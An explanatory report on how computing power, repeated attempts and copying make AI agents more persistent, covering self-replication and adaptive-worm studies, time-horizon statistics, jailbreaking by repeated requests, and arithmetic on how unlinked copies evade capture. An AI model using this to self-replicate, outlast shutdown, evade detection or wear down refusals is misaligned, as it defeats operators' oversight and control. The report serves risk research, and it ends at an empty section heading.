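# Risks from AI agents whose persistence grows with compute and copying

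## What persistence means for an agent that can be copied

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps toward a goal, such as repairing a program or planning a journey. Because an agent is software, its operator can run it for longer, restart it after a failure, copy it or move it to another machine, and each of these mainly requires computing power. The danger an agent poses therefore depends partly on how much computing power is available to it and how many copies are running. Many tests of dangerous abilities measure only what one agent achieves in one run.

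### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. Most models today learn from data. The relevant ones here are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce more of it. A model's learning is stored in its weights, a file of numbers that training repeatedly adjusts. Anyone who has that file can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download, alter and run the resulting open-weight model.

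A language model reads and writes in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. The computing power used to produce them is called inference compute, to distinguish it from the computing power used in training, and engineers often measure it in tokens. Bengio and colleagues report that models allowed to use more computing power to write out intermediate steps before answering have made large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. More inference compute therefore adds some ability even before anyone builds an agent.

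On its own, a model only turns text into more text. The harness is the software around it that supplies instructions, tools and memory. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably for every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output. The model writes a command, the harness runs it on a computer and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition of an agent the ability to plan, adapt when outcomes are uncertain and delegate tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight.

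A copy is one running instance of an agent, and many copies can share the same weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists three components that must be transferred to set up an independent copy on another machine: the weights, the harness and the prompt (the text that states the agent's task). The weights make up nearly all of the data, but an agent that calls a commercial model over the internet doesn't need to move them. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents of this kind, about 50 kilobytes of text is enough to define some of them. Such a copy stops working when the company that runs the model cuts off its access, whereas a copy that carries its own weights doesn't depend on such a company.

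### Continued effort and continued existence

The word "persistence" covers two properties that are easy to confuse. One is continued effort, which means the agent keeps working on a goal despite failures and interruptions. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent to fix a failing test and then go home. The first fix doesn't work, so the agent reads the error message and tries another. The connection drops overnight, and in the morning the agent resumes where it left off.

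The other meaning of persistence is continued existence, meaning that some copy keeps running even though someone has stopped others. An online shop may run its customer-service agent on several servers. When a technician shuts one down for maintenance, the rest keep answering and customers don't notice. Engineers have built websites this way for decades, and people don't find it alarming.

The agent doesn't need anything like a wish to continue in either case, because the software around the model can keep it going. For example, *InferenceBench* (2026) tests agents on making language models run more efficiently. If an agent stops before its time budget runs out, one of the harnesses reopens the session and sends a message with the number of minutes left and an instruction to continue without asking for feedback. The harness repeats this until the time is gone, so even a model that tends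 to finish early works to the end of its budget. Similarly, the operator arranged for the spare servers in the shop. Whether an agent would try to secure either kind of persistence unprompted is a question of propensity, which Air and colleagues separate from capability, the question of whether it would succeed if it tried.

Persistence in pursuing a goal is separate from being hard to remove. An agent that never gives up but runs on a single machine can be stopped by switching that machine off. A thousand idle copies are hard to remove but accomplish nothing. Researchers worry about agents that combine the two properties, because the surviving copies would carry on the work after others were shut down.

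### What computing power can buy

An operator, or an agent with money or stolen access, can use computing power for persistence in four ways. The simplest is a longer run, in which the agent takes more steps on the same task before anyone stops it. The second is more attempts, each starting afresh or from a saved point. The third is more copies running at the same time, which may try different approaches or divide up the work. The fourth is copies on new machines, which matter most for continued existence, particularly when the machines don't belong to the agent's operator. An employer can also pay people for overtime, second tries and extra staff, so the comparison with human workers needs some care, but three differences stand out.

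Copying an AI agent's weights takes only a file transfer, whereas raising and educating a second human expert takes decades. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) describes this way of reproducing as cheap and exact. He adds that a model cannot ordinarily read its own weights, but that an agent with access to a file system could copy the file that holds them and start a new instance. Running the copy is still expensive. Air and colleagues needed two data-centre processors, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, for the largest open-weight model in their experiments, and one such processor for the smaller models. The supply of hardware therefore limits how many copies can run.

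Copies also have identical skills. A firm that hires a hundred people gets varying levels of competence and has to train them all, while a hundred copies of an agent start with everything the first one could do. They also share its blind spots, so they may be worth much less than a hundred capable people who think differently.

The third difference, saved state, is the least familiar. A typical agent's weights do not change while it works. Its findings are in the text of its session and the files it has written, and a harness can store both. The operator can stop the agent on Friday and resume it on Monday, on the same machine or another. The operator can also start five copies from the same saved point and have each try a different next step. A person can leave good notes for a colleague but cannot be copied halfway through a problem with all memories intact. Saved state is limited in practice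 because a model can take in only so much text at once. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) notes that with small models, a password found early on may no longer be in the text the model can see when the agent needs it. The harness in that study therefore had a separate memory for such discoveries.

### How an agent differs from a computer worm

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) defines a worm as a program that spreads between machines by copying itself, with no person directing it. In 2017 the worm WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Later that year NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide. After the first infection, spreading such a worm to another machine requires almost nothing more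 from the attacker. Worms could therefore persist and copy themselves easily long before anyone built a language model.

They have very little continued effort, however. Guan and colleagues explain that a worm's designer equips it in advance with a fixed set of software flaws to exploit. On a machine that has none of those flaws the worm fails, and it will fail in the same way on the hundredth try. This rigidity is what defenders have relied on, since repairing a finite list of flaws has been enough to interrupt the spread. (It has to happen in time. A repair for the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya both used had been available for months before either struck.)

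An agent can examine an unfamiliar machine, work out an approach, and revise it if it fails. Guan and colleagues tested this by building a worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. In a sealed network of 33 varied machines, it copied itself to an average of about 20 within a week. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended. A defender who fixes one flaw therefore blocks only one route, and the agent can look for another.

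The result is better evidence of adaptability than of likely spread in the wild, because the researchers had planted a known type of weakness on every machine. An ordinary worm is a small program that will run almost anywhere, whereas an agent needs a machine that can run its model, or a connection to one. For this reason, Hintze thinks the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect, though he allows that better hardware and algorithms may change that. Zhou and Freeman look at much smaller models on household devices such as television boxes. They expect self-replication there to become possible soon and to be hard to shut down, since it would have no central point to switch off. But they also think it may be slow, with the number of copies doubling over days, whereas WannaCry's entire outbreak took only days. For now, an agent can break into a wider range of machines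 than a worm can, but it spreads more slowly.

### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Researchers began to study such agents before any existed that could do much of this. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the non-profit ARC Evals, now called METR, proposed a threat model named autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) in July 2023. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Megan Kinniment and colleagues use the term for the combined abilities to acquire resources, create copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges in the wild. These abilities reinforce one another. An agent with money can rent a machine to run a copy of itself, and the copy can earn more money. Adaptation keeps the cycle going when, for example, a hosting company closes the account. Kinniment and colleagues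 believed that systems with all these abilities could have far-reaching consequences that would be hard to foresee.

To test how close AI agents were to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), researchers built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, which were among the leading models at the time. The software around each model let it do roughly what a person can do from a text-only command line. The researchers gave the agents 12 tasks, each covering part of what ARA would require. The tasks included searching a computer's files for a password, writing a new language-model agent, and writing a script that starts the agent again whenever its machine restarts, which is a simple form of persistence.

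The agents completed only the easiest tasks, with some progress on the harder ones. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that casual users of GPT-4 or Claude were unlikely to be able to create a dangerous autonomous agent. They did not treat the scores as an upper limit, because they did not believe their four agents showed everything the models could do. The design also left open whether an agent that passed the separate tasks could complete them in sequence. Later agents do far better. Air and colleagues had agents break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81% of the runs it did not refuse.

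The idea also shaped company policy. Anthropic and OpenAI both included replication in their safety rules and later gave it a smaller role. But ARA describes an extreme case, an agent that needs no help from people. Much of the persistence that comes from computing power still depends on people. A criminal group can pay for a thousand attempts by an agent that could never earn enough to cover its own running costs, and a company can leave an agent running for a month because the task seems worth it.

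### One run at one budget

A test result describes a particular model running in a particular harness with a particular amount of computing power. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate the effects of these factors. The paper compares several harnesses for the same coding agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with successive levels. In every configuration, the harnesses ranked in the same order by average score as by average token use. The extra computing power may have produced the better scores, or the better scores may have increased token use, since an agent that reaches a new level has more to do there. The paper does not claim to settle which. Either way, a score is hard to interpret unless the computing budget is reported with it.

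The people who later run an agent may have a larger budget than its testers had. This matters little for a puzzle game, but it matters for safety when the test is whether an agent can break into a network or keep itself running against its operator's wishes. If the agent lacks an ability that no amount of trying can supply, the thousandth run will fail like the first, and the single test was fair. The central question about persistence is when a risk assessment based on one run at one budget understates the danger.

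## How longer runs and repeated attempts change what an agent achieves

An agent that fails 99 times out of 100 will probably look harmless in a single test run. But if every run has the same 1% chance of success, someone who pays for 500 runs will almost certainly get at least one that works.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that an agent succeeds with probability p each time it tries a task, and that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so the chance of at least one success is

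1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. When the chance per attempt, p, is small, an even chance of at least one success takes about 0.7/p attempts, which is 70 attempts at p = 1% and 700 at p = 0.1%. An operator who can run ten times as many attempts can therefore get about the same chance of success from an agent that is a tenth as reliable.

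The formula counts a success even if no one notices it. A programmer with 500 candidate programs can run a test to find the one that works, but someone looking for the one good essay among 500 has to read them. Failed attempts may also make later ones less likely to work. On a guarded computer system, for example, each failure can alert the defenders.

### Attempts that fail for the same reason

The formula does not hold when attempts are not independent. Suppose an agent's success rate per attempt is 2% on half of a set of tasks and 0% on the other half, for an average of 1%. After 100 attempts at each task, the agent has solved about 43% of them, whereas the formula gives 63%. After 500 attempts it has solved 50%, and more attempts will not help because it cannot solve the remaining tasks. The 1% average alone does not distinguish this agent from one that will eventually solve every task.

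Real agents fall between these cases. METR, the non-profit that first proposed the ARA threat model, runs each of its test tasks six times per agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) cites a count across METR's data in which 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

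GPT-5 succeeds at such a task about half the time in a single run. More runs would raise that figure to roughly two thirds fairly quickly. Progress would then be slow but might not stop altogether, because an agent that fails six times in a row may still be able to succeed. An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail all six more than half the time.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues had language models try the same mathematical problems many times and recorded the share solved at least once within k attempts. The negative logarithm of that share, which is close to the failure rate when most problems are solved, fell as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in attempts divided it by the same factor.

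Under a power law, the share of problems solved rises more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if every problem had the same chance of being solved on each attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that a model solves 10% of problems on the first attempt, and that a hundredfold increase in attempts divides the negative logarithm of the share solved by ten. The model would then solve 79% of problems within 100 attempts and 98% within 10,000. If it instead had a 10% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would solve practically all of them within 100 attempts.

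*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference. For any single problem, the quantity does fall exponentially, as the formula requires. The power law appears in the average across problems when the set has a long tail of problems with very small success rates. After 1,000 attempts, the model has probably solved every problem with a success rate well above one in a thousand, leaving the share of problems below that level. If this share shrinks gradually as the level drops, the average improves gradually too. The half-and-half example above is the extreme case, where the share stops shrinking.

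Attacks on a model's safety training show the same pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the success of Best-of-N Jailbreaking, which repeatedly tries to get a model to comply with a forbidden request, also follows a power law in the number of attempts. A refusal on the first request is therefore weaker protection than it looks against an operator who can ask thousands of times. When a replication test counts only the runs in which the model agreed to take part, as Air and colleagues did for Claude Opus 4.6, the refusals it leaves out are not a fixed barrier, because repeated requests may overcome them.

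### Failure during a long task

An agent that can retry a short task needs to succeed only once, but a long task requires it to get many steps right in succession or recover from its mistakes. METR measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do the tasks, times their successful attempts, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. A horizon of two hours does not indicate how long the agent itself can run, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

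In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reported that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of the curves. Suppose the agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in human minutes. The technical name for such a chance is the hazard rate. Success then decays with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. For a task of length L and a 50% horizon T,

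chance of success = 0.5^(L/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent succeeds 25% of the time on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time, and 6% of the time on one four times as long. High reliability requires much shorter tasks, since the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord read the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

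The constant-hazard model fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter fewer. However, it predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues found it to be a sixth to a quarter as long. People also did not follow the model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Under a constant hazard, their success rate would fall below 1% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their errors, or that the average may mix people of different ability.

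Later analyses fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall during a task. Zhao cites one by Hamilton (2026) that found a falling hazard for the leading models, and reports that Ord has since concluded that the hazard probably falls. With a shape parameter of 0.7, which is within the range Hamilton found, an agent would complete a task four times as long as its 50% horizon 16% of the time, compared with 6% under a constant hazard.

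Zhao shows that the horizon curve alone cannot establish whether an agent's hazard, its chance of failing at each moment if it has not already failed, changes during a task. If some tasks are harder than others, the long tasks that an agent completes will tend to be the easy ones, and the hazard will seem to fall with length even when it is constant within every task. Repeated runs supply some of the missing information. Under Zhao's assumptions, if the hazard were constant within tasks, the horizon at which four runs all succeed would be four times shorter than the horizon for one run. Published averages from METR's data put it only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task.

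One of those assumptions is that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open-weight models, using an artificial task whose steps could be scored one by one. Each time, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists of data in the prompt. The artificial task differs from real software work, but the result is evidence against any simple reading of the curves. It also suggests that a piece of work may be easier for a model when it is assigned separately.

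### Current time horizons and their uncertainty

The constant-hazard model predicts an agent's success rate from its time horizon, so an error in the horizon causes an error in the prediction. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, up from about five hours for its predecessor. On a task that takes a person 24 hours, a 12-hour horizon would mean a 25% success rate. The rate would be 4% at the low end of the interval and 78% at the high end.

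The interval is so wide because the test has too few difficult tasks. The version that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more and none takes longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

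Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November, found that a systematic error in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the scale. Tasks hardly get harder for AI agents between about two and 30 minutes of human time, so going from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard per human minute, which would make agents much more likely to fail a 30-minute task than a three-minute one.

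On November 20, 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

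Ordinary work may be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam estimates OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at around 12 minutes. Naam also considers the objection that some of the real tasks were impossible. This objection is serious at an 80% success rate, because if more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would fall short. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that a horizon measured on tidy software tasks applies to an unfamiliar network or a business that has to earn money.

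### Checking the work in stages

A persistent agent can complete a long task in stages instead of one unbroken run. The task four times as long as the 50% horizon, which the agent completes 6% of the time in a single run, can be split into four stages, each as long as the horizon. The agent then completes each stage half the time it tries. Suppose that something checks the result of each attempt, and that after a failure the agent returns to the last saved point and tries again, up to five times.

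The chance that a stage fails five times in a row is 0.5^5, or about 3%, so the chance that all four stages succeed is 0.97^4, or about 88%. This takes between seven and eight stage attempts on average, about twice the work of a single run. Reaching the same 88% by repeating the whole task would take 33 complete runs, or 132 stages' worth of work. The model and its half-life are unchanged, so all of the improvement comes from finding errors early and keeping good work.

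However, the agent's success in this example depends heavily on the accuracy of the check. If the check lets a fifth of failed attempts through, the agent sometimes builds on a faulty stage, and overall success drops from 88% to 46%. If it misses half of them, success drops to 20%, and if it passes everything, success falls back to 6%. Extra computing power helps little, since most of the losses come from bad work that the check approved.

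The attempts at each stage also have to be independent. If the stages resemble the tasks on which METR tested GPT-5, the agent will fail about a third of them every time. Even with retries, it could then complete at most about two thirds of stages, and would succeed at a run of four only about 20% of the time. Trying a different method or a different model may help more than a sixth attempt with the same one.

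It must also be possible to undo a failed stage. An agent can restore a saved copy of a program it has spoiled, but it can't unsend an email. Someone also has to find where the task can be divided. METR deliberately chooses tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Such work can still have stages, but each must pass on what the agent has learnt, including which approaches failed. The saved text and files described earlier can carry this information, though the model can read only a limited amount at once.

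Technical tasks, including harmful ones, tend to be easier to check. An agent can test whether a password works or whether a newly installed model responds. An agent trying to win a person's trust over several months gets much vaguer feedback and may learn of a mistake long after making it.

### Success against token budget

Real agents check and retry within a run, without anyone dividing the task for them. To measure how much they gain from a larger budget, researchers have to run the same agent at several budgets, as later evaluations have begun to do. The clearest results for a dangerous ability come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the institute tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks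 for practising attacks. The larger scenario was a 32-step attack on a corporate network.

Progress rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The operator needed no special skill to get this improvement, only money for the extra tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated what the same model could do with a larger budget.

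Better models made a larger difference than bigger budgets. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with the oldest model to 9.8 with the newest. Because progress grows logarithmically with the token budget, each further gain of the same size takes ten times as many tokens as the last. Completing more steps on average also doesn't necessarily make an agent more likely to finish, since it may get further through a network but still fail every time at the same step near the end.

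METR limits the tokens and time for each run, and staff check afterwards whether the model had enough tokens, to try to keep the budget from distorting the results. A time horizon is therefore a reasonable guide to what an agent can do in one run with an adequate budget. It doesn't measure what the agent could do with hundreds of runs, or with a tool that checks each stage.

### The falling price of an attempt

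The same amount of money buys more attempts every year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost fell much faster. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

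Estimates of how fast token prices fall vary with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier studies in which the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 per year. Another study it cites found a factor of 24.5 per year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2 on another. These are prices for answering questions, and the cost of a long agent run may not fall at the same rate.

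If an agent has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the cost per attempt fell 13-fold in a year, the same money would then buy 1,300 attempts and raise that chance to about 73%. A safety assessment based on the cost of an attack would therefore go out of date even if the developer never changed the model.

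### Does cost rise too steeply with length?

One argument is that costs will keep agents away from long tasks, including dangerous ones. Under the constant-hazard model, an agent with time horizon T, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, completes a task of length L with probability 0.5^(L/T). One success therefore takes 2^(L/T) attempts on average, and each attempt costs more as the task gets longer. The cost per success grows exponentially with task length, while a human worker's pay grows only in proportion to the hours. On this view, cheaper computing power cannot offset this growth, and only a longer time horizon would help.

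The arithmetic is right for an operator who can't judge any of the work until the end, but the results are very different when every stage has a reliable check. The table compares the two cases, assuming independent attempts and unlimited retries. One unit of work is one attempt at a stretch of the task as long as the 50% horizon.

| Task length, in 50% horizons | Success in one run | Work per success, repeating the whole task | Work per success, repeating checked stages |
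|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6% | 64 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 2,048 | 16 |
| 16 | 0.0015% | about 1 million | 32 |

With checked stages, each success costs on average as much as running the agent for twice the length of the task, and shorter stages would lower that cost further. Cheaper computing power therefore extends the length of affordable tasks much more with checked stages than with repeating the whole task. If computing power became 13 times cheaper, an operator who could just afford a task of four horizons by repeating the whole of it could then afford one of about seven, while an operator who could just afford four horizons with checked stages could then afford 52.

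A falling hazard also weakens the argument, though less. With the Weibull shape of 0.7, a task 16 times as long as the horizon takes about 125 attempts per success, compared with 65,536 under a constant hazard. Making 125 attempts is still expensive, but a government or a large criminal group could pay for them if the payoff were large enough.

The part of the argument that still holds is mostly about the time spent checking. Suppose a person has to review each attempt, and a review takes a fifth of the time needed to do the work by hand. If the agent repeats the whole task, then for tasks longer than about 2.3 horizons, reviewing takes longer than doing the work by hand, even if computing power is free. If the task is split into stages that are checked separately, reviewing takes about 40% of the time needed to do the work by hand, whatever the task's length. That is manageable, but an agent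 operating without human help would have to replace the reviewer with an automatic check.

Automatic checks are available mainly in the fields where agents are already improving fastest. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's update, reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful results, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Breaking into computers is closer to coding and mathematics in this respect, and cost is a weak safeguard there. The steep rise in cost still applies to much of the work of running a business or choosing a line of research, where success tends to be harder to define or slower to confirm.

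## What many copies working at once add

An operator with 1,000 hours of agent time can run one agent for six weeks or 1,000 copies for an hour. If the work consists of independent attempts at a short task, the copies finish sooner, but the chance of at least one success is the same because the repeated-attempts formula includes the number of attempts but not their timing. For most other work, the choice affects the outcome. Copies can divide a task, try different approaches and use one another's results, but they can also get in each other's way, all make the same mistake, or lead a defender to the rest of the group.

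### Speed and division of labour

The time that copies save depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and for 10 of those hours each step needs the result of the step before. Ten copies can share the other 90 hours and finish in 19. A hundred copies finish in about 11 hours, and no number of copies can finish in less than 10. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. These estimates are optimistic because they leave out the time copies spend coordinating. Debugging a complex system is nearly all sequential, so extra copies barely speed it up.

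Searching software for flaws is easy to divide among copies, because they can read different files at the same time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of doing this with Claude Mythos Preview. In one, researchers assigned separate agents to particular parts of the code, and the agents did not communicate. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look in 15 open-source projects and reviewed one another's findings. The separate agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The communicating group found 266 using 27 million, about three times as many flaws per token.

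However, roughly half of the flaws the group found were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. Within the assigned code, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from being free to look where flaws were easiest to find, and one long-running agent could have had the same freedom. The agents in the group did build their own tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such specialisation to beat uncoordinated search in future.

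### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

A company can already run thousands of agents on a single problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and produce infinite speeds even when the force on the fluid is smooth. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

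That comes to at most 880,000 hours, or about 100 years, of continuous agent time. The true figure is probably much lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems only after a group of nearly 100 had spent about 50 hours solving a related question about the Euler equations. While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens written for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. The tokens for Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million of that. Most governments but few individuals could pay that much.

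Much of the variety in approach came from OpenAI's researchers. They asked some groups to prove that the equations always behave well and others to prove that they can break down, and they encouraged different methods. After a while, they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had received such a summary. The proof could also be checked unusually well, because another model could rewrite it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step.

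OpenAI did not report what a single agent, or a hundred, would have achieved with the same number of tokens, so the run does not show how much using thousands of agents added. The discovery also may not have been entirely unaided, because OpenAI began work after hearing rumours of a solution and cannot rule out that anonymised data from two mathematicians working on a related problem had helped to improve its models.

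### Coordination costs and shared blind spots

Dividing work among agents creates extra work, and on some tasks this outweighs the benefit. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites experiments by Kim and colleagues in which coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks. The paper itself studies agents that serve different users but share a resource. In one setting, four to 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of jobs to run overnight, and their shared token budget was too small for all the jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not.

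Larger teams also had more idle members. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share that took any action fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5. In another setting, agents ordered food or made a booking for a group in which one user had made a special request. In at least 94% of completed runs, someone sent the request to the agent that completed the order, but in a third to a half of runs, that agent placed the order when the request was not yet in the text it was reading.

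Better engineering can reduce some of these problems. Paliskara and colleagues repeated runs that had failed in this way with Opus 5, adding a simple software rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, the repeated runs succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 46% without it.

The users in that study wanted different things, but agents with a shared goal have also worked together poorly. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game together, and every group produced a bad one. In the largest groups, two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Most of the newer models avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files and hardly collaborating. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of its changes. Putting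 one agent in charge made little difference to the quality of the games.

Identical copies also tend to make identical choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their first piece of work the same name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and with no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

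Slightly varying what the copies read can help with this problem. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between two services. A group completed all eight available jobs only if at least six agents chose one service and at least two chose the other. Groups did better when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one. With two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases, so the improvement came from spreading the choices within each group. OpenAI's varied instructions to its mathematics agents may have had a similar benefit, although varied instructions cannot supply an ability that the model lacks.

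### When catching one copy stops the others

So far a failed attempt has cost only computing power. Against a guarded target, it can also end the run. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with a chance of 1% and leads to the agent being caught with a chance of 4%. In the remaining 95% of cases nothing happens, and the agent tries again. Only success or capture ends the sequence, and success is one-fifth of their combined probability:

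0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 20%

A single agent that keeps retrying therefore has a 20% chance of succeeding before it is caught, however long its operator is willing to run it. On average, it makes only 20 attempts before it either succeeds or is caught. Without detection, 500 attempts, each with the same 1% chance of success, would almost guarantee at least one success.

Suppose the operator runs ten copies, and catching one leaves the others running. Each copy has its own 20% chance, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If catching any copy stops all ten, and the copies take turns, the group's chance is exactly 20%, the same as a single agent's. If they all try at once, it is between 16% and 24%, depending on whether a success counts when the defender catches another copy in the same round. Copies that are all stopped together succeed or get caught much sooner than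 one agent would, but they are hardly more likely to succeed.

The links between copies therefore matter as much as their number. Ten copies would succeed 36% of the time if split into two separate groups of five, and 67% of the time if split into five separate pairs. If copies take turns, enlarging a linked group does not raise its chance of success, whereas adding one unlinked copy to a single agent raises the chance from 20% to 36%.

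A link between copies helps the defender only if the defender responds fast enough. If 100 linked copies can each make an attempt before anyone reacts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Stopping the copies afterwards does little good if the successful one has already sent stolen data elsewhere.

Copies can be linked if they use the same cloud account or the same stolen password, or depend on one company to run their model. They can also be linked by a shared method, which a defender who has seen it once can recognise elsewhere. Communication links them too. Shared notes save each copy from rediscovering what the others know, but a defender who finds the notes learns about all the copies. Copies that never communicate are harder to trace to one another, but they give up most of the benefits of working together.

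### The Hugging Face incident

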